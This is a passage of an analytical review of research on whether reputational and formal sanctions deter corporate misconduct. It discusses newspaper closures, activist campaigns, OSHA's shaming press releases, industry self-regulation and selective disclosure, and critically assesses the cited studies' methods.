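Moore and colleagues found that shares fell 4.8 percentage points less at companies that had hired a new chief executive from outside in the year of the restatement or the year before than at companies that kept the same one. Promoting an insider made no detectable difference. Their model predicts a small rise in the share price when a company announces a later restatement under a new outsider. They suggest that investors blame the departed executive and see the new announcement as a clean-up. They expected the benefit to be greater for repeat offenders, but could not confirm it with only 23 such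 cases.

Investors may instead have sold their shares when the old chief executive left, because a sudden change at the top is often a sign of trouble. The company would then have suffered the same loss in value before the four days that the study measures. Even if investors were reassured, the study doesn't show that the new leaders ran a more honest company.

### Which punishments go with less reoffending?

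If the market's reaction weakens after the first scandal, deterrence depends more on formal punishment. Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981. They found some evidence that past guilty verdicts reduced reoffending, and that making antitrust crimes felonies instead of misdemeanours did too. But the results varied with the method, and industry characteristics had a much stronger effect than punishment.

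Shirley compares two ways of settling a criminal case in the United States. A company can plead guilty and be convicted, or it can sign a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a conviction while the company changes its compliance rules, often under an independent monitor. In theory, a conviction should do more damage to a company's reputation, since the company may lose contracts, licences and clients. If reputational losses deter misconduct, convicted companies should behave better afterwards than those that sign agreements.

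Companies that avoided conviction became less likely to face another criminal prosecution, the most direct measure of reoffending, and less likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. But the companies that avoided conviction also became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

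Monitoring may explain some of these mixed results. Shirley cites work by Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left. Data problems may also play a part. The violations database gives the date a case ended, so Shirley assumed that the conduct took place two years earlier. Some violations counted as coming after the settlement may therefore have come before it.

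Prosecutors choose which companies get which deals without publishing their reasons, and they offer agreements more often to larger companies. Shirley therefore presents the results as associations. In the raw figures, most repeat offenders had settled without conviction, and the advantage of these agreements appears only in the statistical model.

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing reputational with formal sanctions. In China, the securities regulator issues fines and warnings for the worst accounting frauds. Its regional offices handle moderate cases, mostly by ordering the company to correct the problem. The stock exchanges handle minor cases by publicly criticising or condemning the company, which does little beyond naming and shaming it. In their model, fines, warnings and correction orders are associated with less reoffending, public criticism with no difference, and public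 condemnation with more.

The numbers behind this apparently strong evidence against shaming are odd. Fines and warnings made up 32% of the decisions against repeat offenders and only 20% of those against first-time offenders, the opposite of what the model implies. The model's estimate is so large that, taken literally, a repeat offence would almost never end in a fine, yet 104 of the 237 fines in the sample were for repeat offences. The model also seems to relate each offence to the punishment for that same offence. Because a punishment can only deter later offences, the right comparison is between the earlier punishment and later conduct.

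The fines themselves also seem too small to deter misconduct, since the law capped them at 600,000 yuan (about $87,000) throughout the study period. Wang and colleagues suggest that investors added to the penalty by demanding a higher return to hold the company's shares. They estimate that this return rose by 0.4 percentage points after fines and warnings and by 0.2 points after correction orders. The estimate for exchange rebukes was also 0.2 points, but it was less precise and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that investors impose a reputational sanction when the state punishes a company but not when an exchange condemns it. Investors may have reacted to rebukes about as much as to correction orders.

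## Do press coverage and activist campaigns change what the exposed firm does?

A newspaper story or a boycott can reach a firm's customers, staff and the people who live beside its factories, while a stock exchange's rebuke reaches few people outside finance. Journalists write more about firms that behave badly, so researchers can't measure the effect of that attention by comparing firms the press covers with firms it ignores. They need a change in coverage that is unrelated to the firm's behavior.

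### When the local newspaper closes

The closure of a newspaper comes close to such a change. American local papers lost readers and advertisers to the internet, and when one shuts for that reason, nearby factories have one fewer newspaper to report on them. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter treated these closures as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some firms and not for others. They found 33 closures of daily papers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and offices of listed companies. They took their misconduct data from Violation Tracker, a database of American enforcement cases with penalties of at least $5,000. The full sample has 26,450 violations at 10,647 sites from 2000 to 2017.

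The Rocky Mountain News in Denver broke a story about fraud at the telecoms company Qwest in 2003, a year before federal regulators acted against it. The newspaper closed in 2009. For each Denver site, the study takes the change in violations from 2006–2008 to 2009–2011 and subtracts the change over the same years at sites in places that kept their newspapers, which cancels out any nationwide rise or fall in violations.

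"When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town" reports that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% in the three years after a local newspaper closed. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from how the paper measured them, though the paper concludes from it that sites went on to commit costlier offences.

For each site and year, the researchers analysed the natural logarithm of one plus the number of violations and the natural logarithm of one plus the penalties in dollars. More than nine in ten site-years had no violations, so both measures are zero for them. As the table shows, an ordinary violation raises the penalty measure much more than the count measure.

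| One site in one year | Violations measure | Penalties measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0 | 0 | – |
| One violation with the median penalty, $15,375 | 0.69 | 9.64 | 13.9 |
| Reported effect of a closure | 0.0106 | 0.1519 | 14.3 |

The ratio between the two reported effects is almost the same as for a single ordinary violation. A modest increase in ordinary violations would therefore produce both figures, even if the typical penalty had not changed.

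Neither figure is a true percentage, either. If the researchers had recorded penalties in thousands of dollars, the same extra violations would have given an effect of about 4%. The study's comparison of affected sites with similar sites in the same state and industry is a better guide. After the closures, the violations measure averaged 0.0513 at the affected sites, about 14% higher than the 0.0450 at the others. The penalties measure was about 16% higher. So violations probably rose by about one-seventh, and penalties by a similar proportion. The study's dollar estimate, about $1.2 million in extra penalties per closure, is less reliable because it applies the 15.2% to an average penalty that a few very large cases dominate.

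A town in decline might lose its newspaper just as its factories start to cut corners, in which case the closure would not be the cause. Several results count against this:

- The increase came almost entirely from large companies and from companies that local papers had often written about. Smaller and less familiar companies in the same counties showed little change.
- The effect was much larger where the county had few papers. The main text defines this group as counties with a single paper, while the appendix defines it as counties with three or fewer.
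- Affected sites also did worse than other sites of the same company in the same year, though this result is significant only at the 10% level.

Heese and colleagues also used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, to isolate newspaper closures unrelated to the local economy. This test adds little because Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, and such a weak link can badly distort the estimates.

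Recorded violations could also have changed because regulators were looking more or less closely, but the number of workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after newspaper closures. If reporters had been helping officials find offences, officials would have found fewer after the closures, so the true increase would be larger than the recorded one. Toxic releases, which companies must report to the government whether or not an inspector visits, also rose by about 18% at the 862 sites with data, on a similar logarithmic measure.

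This is good evidence that the chance of exposure restrains firms. It is weaker evidence about firms that have already been through a scandal, because the study does not examine them separately. Some of the increase may also be misconduct that companies moved from towns with a newspaper to towns without one. The towns with a newspaper are part of the comparison group, so each moved offence would count twice, as a rise in one town and a fall in the other.

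### Neighbours, national papers and good works

Choi and Valente (2023), in *The Crisis in Local Newspapers and Organizational Wrongdoing*, studied American metropolitan areas from 2007 to 2015. Areas with few newspapers had more corporate wrongdoing only where community ties were weak. Where ties were strong, news about firms apparently spread without a newspaper. The strength of community ties mattered only for internal wrongdoing, which the public is less likely to see for itself.

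Lee, Wu and Bednar (2026), in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, found what looks like the opposite of the closure result. They followed 3,441 listed firms between 1996 and 2014, including some in the 76 counties whose newspaper closed, merged or stopped printing daily. In a smaller check of seven papers and 54 firms, coverage fell from about ten articles per firm before the papers declined to fewer than one afterwards.

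The outcome in this study is a social responsibility score from the ratings firm MSCI, equal to the number of good practices its analysts credit to a company minus the number of concerns they raise. After a local paper declined, scores rose by 0.35 on average, about a sixth of the usual spread between firms. They rose most at firms with plenty of coverage from national newspapers and financial analysts, and fell slightly at firms that the national press mostly ignored. Firms also put out more press releases about their good works. Lee and colleagues, who interviewed 22 journalists and 20 executives, think companies use good works to stay visible when the local paper no longer writes about them.

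Both studies find the strongest response among well-known companies, but in different directions. After a newspaper declined, prominent companies broke more rules at their plants in one study and scored better for responsibility in the other, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the violations. A company could easily do both, because funding a charity near headquarters costs less than maintaining safety guards at a distant warehouse. The studies don't show that the same companies did so. The first looks at newspaper declines in the plant's county and the second at declines in the headquarters' county, and only 18 of the 76 declines in the second were outright closures.

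### What exposed firms repair

The closures show what happens when coverage stops. Researchers have also studied what firms do after reporters name them in damaging stories.

One of these studies, *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, covers Russia between 1999 and 2002, when the controlling owners of many companies were taking assets or profits at the expense of the other shareholders and courts offered little protection. The investment fund Hermitage responded by giving foreign journalists stories about companies in which it held shares. Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales found that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the chance that a company would reverse an abuse by five percentage points.

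Worse abuses attract both more articles and more opposition, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of coverage. The study instead used Hermitage's shareholdings to predict coverage, because companies the fund held received more press attention than equally abusive companies it did not hold. This method assumes that Hermitage influenced these companies only through the press. If the fund also lobbied officials or threatened to sue, some of the five points is due to those efforts.

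Zingales adds that coverage worked only when a company had broken a widely accepted social norm. That may help explain why, in a contrary result that Heese and colleagues cite, American companies did not change executive pay after the press criticised it. Many shareholders and directors think high pay is legitimate, so a critical article may do little harm to a company's reputation with the people it needs.

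Tax avoidance is a useful test because the public and shareholders want different things. Between 2013 and 2021, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked records on more than 800,000 companies and trusts in tax havens. *A Leak in Paradise* (Bilicka and Traini, 2026) compares multinationals named in the leaks with unnamed ones. The named firms appointed more directors, especially in operations, audit and finance, paid higher dividends and reduced their presence in tax havens. Their effective tax rates, the share of profit they paid in tax, did not rise.

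The firms changed a good deal, but the tax authorities gained nothing. Bilicka and Traini suggest that the firms may have been responding to public scrutiny and to concern that managers were diverting money to themselves. More directors in audit and finance, and bigger dividends, would address the concern about managers. The firms made repairs for shareholders, who deal with them directly, but not for taxpayers, who are third parties, as the victim rule would predict. Campaigners who wanted firms to pay more tax might count fewer haven subsidiaries as a victory, even though the firms did not pay more.

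### Which scandals the press reports

Press coverage can hurt a firm only if its misconduct is reported, and newspapers report some firms' misconduct more than others'. Stäbler and Fischer, in *Media Bias in Reporting on Corporate Scandals*, collected 1,054 cases of corporate misconduct and checked which ones 77 leading outlets in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Britain and France had reported. The outlets covered misconduct by popular brands 39% more often than misconduct by other companies, and misconduct by foreign companies 80% more often than misconduct by domestic ones. Liberal outlets reported misconduct more than conservative ones.

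Outlets with a close advertising partnership with the offender were 45% less likely to report the case. Their chance of reporting it fell to as little as 9.5%, which implies about 17% without the partnership. Editors of leading German outlets said that advertising did not affect their reporting.

These biases can change whether a firm decides to offend. The firm with a good name in the first section's table refrained because its expected loss of 12 was larger than its gain of 10. If friendly newspapers cut the reputational part of that loss by 45%, the total falls to 8.4 and the offence becomes profitable. This is unlikely in a big city, where a rival paper without the advertising contract can print the story. A town with one paper has no such rival, which fits the finding that closures did most harm where papers were scarce. Some surviving papers may also have done little to expose misconduct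 by local firms. Heese and colleagues cite a case study in which the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemicals company DuPont, an important advertiser and local employer.

Stäbler and Fischer estimate that cases reported by at least four American outlets cost the firm an average of $321 million in US stock market value. Coverage may not have caused all of that loss, since four outlets are more likely to report a serious offence than a trivial one. The European study of 345 cases described earlier found that the length of coverage made no difference after accounting for what the articles said.

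Coverage also depends on who is pushing for it. Hermitage's campaign worked because the fund, which had money at stake, briefed reporters. Activists do this for people who have no such fund to do it for them.

### Sweatshops and wages

During the 1990s activists accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of buying shoes from Indonesian factories that paid very low wages. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) used data on Indonesian manufacturing plants to test whether the workers gained. They compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began.

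Harrison and Scorse needed the comparison because Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage steeply, partly under pressure from the US government. In an earlier draft, they estimated that the minimum wage increases and the campaigns together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%. In the published article, they attribute a large rise to the campaigns themselves. Profits and investment fell at targeted plants, and smaller ones became more likely to close, but they found no significant loss of jobs overall.

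The campaign against the shoe brands is the clearest case of pressure changing a firm's practice rather than its image, because the evidence is what plants paid their workers, not what the brands announced. It is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the victim rule, since the workers were third parties to American shoppers, who got the same shoes either way. The campaign made some shoppers care about people they would never meet, and the brands passed the pressure down to suppliers. A leak about tax havens could in principle have had the same effect, but shoppers can't tell which shoes come from companies that pay their full tax.

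Bartley and Child's *Shaming the Corporation* (2014) examines which firms activists targeted in the American campaigns. Activists were most likely to target large, powerful firms and firms in markets where image mattered, which made them easier to shame. Involvement in global trade did not by itself explain the choice. Their earlier article, *Movements, Markets and Fields* (2011), examines the campaigns' effects on firms from 1993 to 2000. Sales suffered at only some of the targeted firms, but specialist raters of corporate responsibility lowered the targets' ratings.

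Activists with a small budget will sensibly pick the firm most likely to give way, which limits how far we can generalise from successful campaigns. A high success rate against famous shoe brands is weak evidence of what the same tactics would achieve against a maker of industrial valves, whose customers may not know or care what activists think of it.

### Boycotts and good works

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied which boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 won concessions. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. King has estimated that about a quarter of boycotts that get national media coverage succeed. The many boycotts without such coverage presumably succeed less often.

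In the simple deterrence condition, a firm that has already lost part of its good name has less to lose, and so is harder to deter from offending again. King's result on falling reputations suggests that a weakened firm may be easier to pressure, perhaps because its managers can't risk another bad quarter. Both could be true, since such a firm may be more tempted to commit an offence it expects to keep hidden and also quicker to settle a dispute that is already public.

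McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts from the same years and counted each firm's "prosocial claims", public statements about its good works and values, before and after the boycott began. Firms made significantly more of these claims afterwards. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more media attention, when the firm had a better reputation, and when it had already made many such claims. McDonnell and King think the claims dilute the bad news, since a reporter or shopper who looks up the firm will find them alongside news of the boycott.

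Media attention made a firm more likely to concede and more likely to advertise its virtues. A campaigner who sees a flurry of announcements after a boycott can't tell from them whether the firm has conceded or is only advertising its virtues. The claims may be true, and the firm may well give more to charity than before, but they usually have nothing to do with the complaint. An increase in them is therefore a symbolic response unless the firm also changes the disputed practice.

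### Cage-free eggs

Campaigns for cage-free eggs are a good test of whether companies keep their promises, because campaigners asked each company for a measurable pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given year. Animal welfare groups first negotiated with companies, then used petitions, protests and bad publicity against those that refused. Between 2015 and 2018 they won pledges from almost all of the largest American and European retailers, fast food chains and caterers.

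Advocates then publicly tracked which companies had kept their pledges. Lewis Bollard, who directed farm animal welfare grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reported in 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free. That was 88% of those whose deadlines had passed by the end of 2022, a rate few other corporate pledges match.

The figure needs some care because Bollard's foundation paid for many of the campaigns and trackers rely heavily on companies' own reports. The count also gives a small hotel chain the same weight as a national grocer, and it leaves out pledges that were not yet due, including those of several big American supermarkets that had promised to finish by 2025. Kroger, one of the largest, replaced its original pledge with a lower and later target. A count of eggs or hens would therefore be less favorable than a count of companies. Some American states also banned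 the sale of eggs from caged hens during these years, so companies there would have had to switch anyway.

Cost probably explains much of the success. A restaurant chain that gives in pays more for one ingredient and can calculate the increase in advance. If a campaign threatens to cost it more than that in lost sales and management time, conceding is cheaper. On this reasoning, a campaign of the same size would fail if its demand threatened the firm's main source of profit. That would be a reason to expect much less from similar campaigns against oil companies, even if the public were equally angry.

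### What successful pressure has in common

Four features keep turning up in the cases where a firm changed its practice, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The cage-free campaigns and the Russian cases both involved specific demands, and in the Russian cases a company could reverse a particular abuse. The firms named in the offshore leaks faced general disapproval and could choose their own remedy. But no study here compares precise and vague demands made in similar campaigns against the same kind of firm. Specific demands may also tend to be cheaper to meet, and companies may comply for that reason.

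It is hard to assess whether companies keep more of their promises when outsiders can check them, because researchers can only measure fulfilment of the promises that can be checked. Wages and egg sourcing leave records, but a promise to "respect workers' dignity" does not, so it will never appear in a fulfilment rate, whether or not the company keeps it. It is reasonable to think that outside checks lead companies to keep more promises, and the newspaper closures support that indirectly, but the cage-free record alone doesn't prove it.

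The evidence that a customer-facing brand matters is stronger. Well-known brands attract more coverage, activists target them more often, and the Indonesian campaigns raised wages at suppliers of such brands. But this evidence is subject to selection bias because campaigners rarely target obscure companies. Fame can also lead firms to talk more without behaving better, as McDonnell and King found for firms with good reputations.

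The best evidence is for continued pressure, though most of it concerns monitoring rather than campaigning. After newspapers closed, violations rose over the next year or two at sites whose rules and regulators had not changed. Companies that had settled with American prosecutors also committed more violations after their monitors left. Cage-free campaigners kept publishing companies' names for years after the companies pledged to go cage-free, but nobody has compared their results with those of a similar campaign that ended once companies had pledged.

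## Does exposing one firm restrain the others?

A cage-free pledge binds only the company that made it, but publicity about one firm's misconduct may also lead other firms to behave better to avoid similar coverage. The best evidence of this general deterrence comes from an American safety regulator that began issuing press releases about the worst employers it found.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

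The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in American workplaces. It has few inspectors, and the law limits its fines. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than one in a hundred of the workplaces they cover. In May 2009 OSHA headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About one inspection in a hundred led to fines that large. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA never announced the rule, so employers could learn of it only by seeing a release or hearing about one.

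Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff for OSHA's releases to measure their effect. A plant fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a release. For each plant near the cutoff, Johnson looked at OSHA's inspections of other workplaces in the same sector, within 5 km, over the next three years. If inspectors found fewer violations around plants just above the cutoff than around those just below it, the releases were the likely cause.

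Johnson found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection above the cutoff, against an average of 2.3. But OSHA's offices often ignored the rule, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each release, a fall of 73%. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could be as small as a fifth.

The effect weakened with distance, as Johnson shows by drawing wider circles around the named plant:

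| Workplaces in the same sector within | Fewer violations per inspection after a release | Average without one | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

Johnson's widely quoted claim that one release deters as much as 210 inspections is based on the 50 km circle, not the 73%. *Regulation by Shaming*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives his inputs. OSHA makes about 311 inspections within that circle over three years, and violations there fall by 30%. An ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194, so the published 210 presumably comes from unrounded numbers. An earlier version of the study, Johnson (2017), counted only the 5 km circle and estimated that one release was worth at least 40 inspections. Both figures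 count only an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, although it may also deter violations at neighbouring ones. Releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has to inspect a plant before it can issue a release about it.

### Seeing only the plants that inspectors visit

OSHA records violations only where it inspects, and many inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Suppose a press release scares the owners of the most dangerous plant in town into repairing its machines. The plant avoids the accident that would have brought an inspector, so it drops out of the data, and the average for the remaining plants looks better partly because the worst one is missing.

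Johnson repeated the test using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, because these don't depend on events at the plant. Fines at neighbouring workplaces fell by about 43% in these inspections, compared with 45% in all inspections, though the 43% estimate is less precise. The 2017 version also found that press releases didn't change the number of planned inspections.

Another check uses the years before 2009, when only two OSHA regions had the $40,000 rule. Violations near plants fined just above $40,000 dropped only in those two regions, so the drop came from the releases and not from some other consequence of a $40,000 fine.

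Serious accidents are a better measure of safety than inspectors' counts, since OSHA investigates when a worker dies or three or more go to hospital. In the 2017 version, these investigations were 47% less common around plants just above the cutoff. The direction of this result may be right, but its size is hard to believe. Only about a quarter of those plants got a release because of the cutoff, so each release would have to prevent more accidents than these neighbourhoods had on average.

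### Why the neighbours improved

Managers might improve safety after reading a release because they now expect OSHA to inspect them, or because they fear publicity of their own. If they were learning what OSHA cared about, they should have fixed mainly the kinds of violation the release described. Inspectors found 0.22 fewer violations of those rules and 0.22 fewer of all other rules, and Johnson took this as evidence against learning. But the named rules accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so their violations fell by 25% and the others by 15%, which means some learning is possible.

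His main evidence that employers feared their workers' response is that releases reduced violations only where unions were strong. Within 10 km of the named plant, a release cut violations by about 1.8 per inspection in counties where unions were common but had no effect in counties where they were rare. Violations also did not fall in states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting employees refuse to pay union dues. According to the 2017 version, the strength of local unions mattered whether or not the plant itself had a union. Workers who read that a nearby employer is dangerous may demand repairs or higher pay from their own employer, or leave, and this is easier where unions are strong.

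This is a reasonable explanation, but Johnson did not observe any workers making demands. Places with strong unions also differ from other places in other ways, including their politics and industries. Customers may also have played a part. The Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA issued a press release about the supplier.

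### What happened at the named plant

The effect on the named plant matters most for repeat misconduct, but the evidence for it is weak. Plants just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than plants just below it, which averaged 2.54. When inspections that followed complaints, referrals and accidents are excluded, the difference shrinks to 0.64, and chance could easily explain it. An early draft, Johnson (2014), found mostly insignificant effects that depended on how wide a band of fines he compared.

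The 1.40 figure is also too large to take literally. Crossing the cutoff raised a plant's chance of a release by only about 20 percentage points. If releases caused the whole difference, each one would have removed about seven violations from plants that averaged two or three. The 2017 version describes its results on this point as suggestive.

The named plant may respond less to the publicity than its neighbours do, because OSHA has already inspected and fined it, which improves safety even without publicity. The plant may also have few ways to show workers or customers that it has changed, and it has already lost some of its good name, while its neighbours still have clean records to protect.

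### The objection from a former OSHA head

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that employers dislike the releases but that he doubted they had such far-reaching effects. "There are too many variables with respect to safety," he said. The comparison deals with most of this objection, because other influences on safety should be about the same on both sides of the cutoff. Foulke also expected any effect to be short-lived, but in Johnson's data violations were still lower in the third year, by about as much as in the first six months.

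His stronger point is that a release requires a large fine, so an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty never appears in the newspaper. Johnson's results show that naming some employers affected others, but they don't show that OSHA named the ones with the worst safety problems.

### What became of the policy

The Trump administration halted the policy in 2017, according to Johnson. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reported that OSHA's first release after that year's inauguration promoted a safety partnership with a construction trade group. In September 2020 the Department of Labor told its agencies to stop announcing penalties, except in extraordinary circumstances, until they had won or settled the case or the employer had not contested the penalty by the deadline. According to Safety+Health's *DOL guidance memo instructs OSHA to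 halt news releases about employer penalties*, the department's reason was that a release stays prominent in online searches even if the accusation later proves unjustified. This is a fair concern, since a reputational sanction has no appeal process. But delay also makes the news older and less alarming by the time it reaches neighbouring employers.

Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noticed that the releases had returned by the end of the Biden administration and stopped again when Trump took office in January 2025. They resumed that April. OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) lists 27 about safety citations or settlements between January and late August 2026. It is unclear whether OSHA still uses a fixed cutoff to decide which employers to name. With so few releases, most workplaces will not have had one about a nearby firm in their sector.

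OSHA is also bringing fewer cases that could lead to a press release. Good Jobs First, the research group that runs Violation Tracker, found that OSHA brought 35% fewer cases in the first nine months of the second Trump administration than in the same period of earlier administrations, and that its penalties were 47% lower (Insurance Journal, 2026).

### Tainted peers and lucky rivals

When one firm is exposed, other firms can also lose or gain money directly, even if they did nothing wrong. Customers and investors may suspect the whole industry, or they may leave the guilty firm for its rivals.

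Volkswagen's emissions scandal both helped and hurt other German car brands. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used American car sales to estimate its effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. These brands gained some of Volkswagen's former customers but lost other buyers who no longer wanted diesel cars. Their largest losses came from buyers thinking less of German carmakers in general, and in total they lost billions of dollars in sales. Buyers had some reason to be suspicious. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions.

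Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve (2009) found in *Undeserved Loss* that after a scandal over executive pay and perks at the Swedish insurer Skandia, customers also withdrew money from innocent firms, especially those that resembled Skandia.

An accusation against one firm does not always hurt its rivals. In *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*, Ivana Naumovska and Dovev Lavie (2021) studied how investors treat other firms in the accused firm's industry. They found both stigma and a competitive benefit, and the balance depended on how much the firms' product markets overlapped. A close competitor can win the accused firm's customers, while a firm that shares only the industry label may come under suspicion without gaining any business.

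The direction of the spillover changes each firm's incentive to behave. The firm with a good name in the first section's table gains 10 from an offence and has a one-in-five chance of exposure. If exposed, it pays 20 in legal costs and loses 40 in reputation. Suppose a rival's scandal has already broken, and exposure would still leave the firm 40 worse off than before that scandal. These figures are again invented and in millions of dollars.

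| Effect of the rival's scandal on the firm if it stays clean | Further reputational loss if it is exposed too | Expected cost of offending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | refrains |
| Loses 15 because customers blame the whole industry | 25 | 9 | offends |
| Gains 10 because customers leave the rival | 50 | 14 | refrains |

Shared blame weakens the incentive because the firm has already suffered part of the penalty for misconduct without committing any. A rival's scandal deters best when customers can identify honest firms and reward them. Shared blame can still deter if the scandal also brings more scrutiny. If inspectors respond by checking the whole industry, and the chance of exposure rises from 20% to 30%, the expected cost in the second row rises to 13.5 and the firm refrains from misconduct.

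### When an industry polices itself

If every firm suffers for one firm's mistakes, the firms have a common interest in preventing them. The chemical industry faced this problem after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that accidents at one American chemical firm hurt the share prices of others, and that the harm grew after Bhopal.

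In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on safety, pollution and dealing with the public. Barnett and King found that one firm's accidents did less damage to other firms after that. The programme apparently reassured investors.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the reported toxic releases of firms in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical firms. Members polluted more than comparable firms before the programme began and improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. Because the industry association had no explicit penalty for members that fell short, a firm could share in the industry's better image while leaving the expense of cleaner production to others.

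Both results fit a symbolic response by a whole industry, but Barnett and King studied accidents, which make the news, while King and Lenox studied routine emissions, which mostly do not. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that the programme raised pollution at members' plants but reduced their accidents. If so, members improved where one firm's failure most visibly hurts the others, and neglected the harm that fell mainly on nearby residents. Firms would do roughly that if they cared more about their reputation with investors and regulators than about the programme's stated aims.

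The American nuclear power industry went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and shows their chief executives how the plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits this peer pressure with improvements, but stresses that it was backed by a government regulator with the power to close plants. The evidence is weaker than for the chemical industry because there was no similar group of utilities outside the scheme for comparison. Still, the contrast between the two industries suggests that shared blame makes an industry police itself only if members can see each other's performance and someone can punish poor performers. Nuclear utilities also seldom compete with one another for customers, which probably made it easier for them to share bad news.

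## Does scrutiny reduce misconduct or push it out of view?

Any firm under scrutiny may be tempted to improve only what outsiders can see. Chemical firms in Responsible Care, for example, seem to have cut their accidents but not their routine pollution. A firm may also publish only its flattering figures, sell the offending plant, withhold bad news or record fewer of its injuries. A researcher who relies on what the firm discloses will then mistake concealment for reform. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that a firm is behaving worse, because a firm that has to be more open may get caught more often even while its behavior improves.

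### Publishing the flattering figures

Selective disclosure means reporting the measures on which a firm does well and omitting those on which it does badly. Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* measured it for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. The version published in 2016 adds Zhou as a co-author. The paper used estimates from the data firm Trucost of how much environmental damage each company causes and which pollutants and resources account for it. A company's score is the share of these pollutants and resources that it reports on minus the share of its total damage that the reported ones account for.

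In their example, a railway produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 cause 51% of its damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. If it published only the other five, it would score about −0.30 and look much less open, though its report would cover nearly as much of the damage. A company scores zero if it publishes everything or nothing. The score therefore measures how misleading a report is, and a silent company does not count as misleading.

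Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to international norms of openness. They argue that dirty companies attract more attention, so they risk more by misleading people. Scrutiny seems to have made reports more honest. It may not have reduced pollution, which the data didn't measure directly. Trucost estimated damage from a company's sales in each industry, so two companies with the same sales in the same industries would get the same estimate even if one had installed filters.

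A company's silence is hard to interpret, because clean companies may also have reasons to keep quiet. *Why media attention on climate action can backfire for clean companies* (Moist, 2026) describes a study by Gautam Pant and Nima Safaei of more than 300,000 news articles about American listed firms. Coverage of climate action was associated with weaker financial results at low-polluting firms, whether the articles praised or criticised them. Pant and Safaei think the attention brings pressure to do more, which costs money.

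### Selling the plant

A firm can also get rid of its pollution by selling the factory that produces it. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. It uses an index of the pressure on each owner from investors, ratings agencies, local politics and past environmental incidents. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a firm became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, while closures and efforts to cut pollution rose by only 9–31%. Each percentage is relative to that response's own average, so the figures don't show that selling was the most common response.

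In an earlier draft, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2022) isolate the effect of exposure. After a publicly reported environmental incident, a firm's chance of selling a polluting plant rose by 1.3 percentage points, or 92% of the average chance of about 1.4%. Incidents were not linked to sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals, so the firms were not simply selling assets because they were in trouble.

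Pollution changed no differently at the sold plants than at plants that kept their owners. The buyer might have cleaned up its other plants, or the seller might have kept the plants it knew how to improve. Duchin and colleagues therefore added up the emissions of all the buyers' and sellers' plants, and the total did not fall after the sales.

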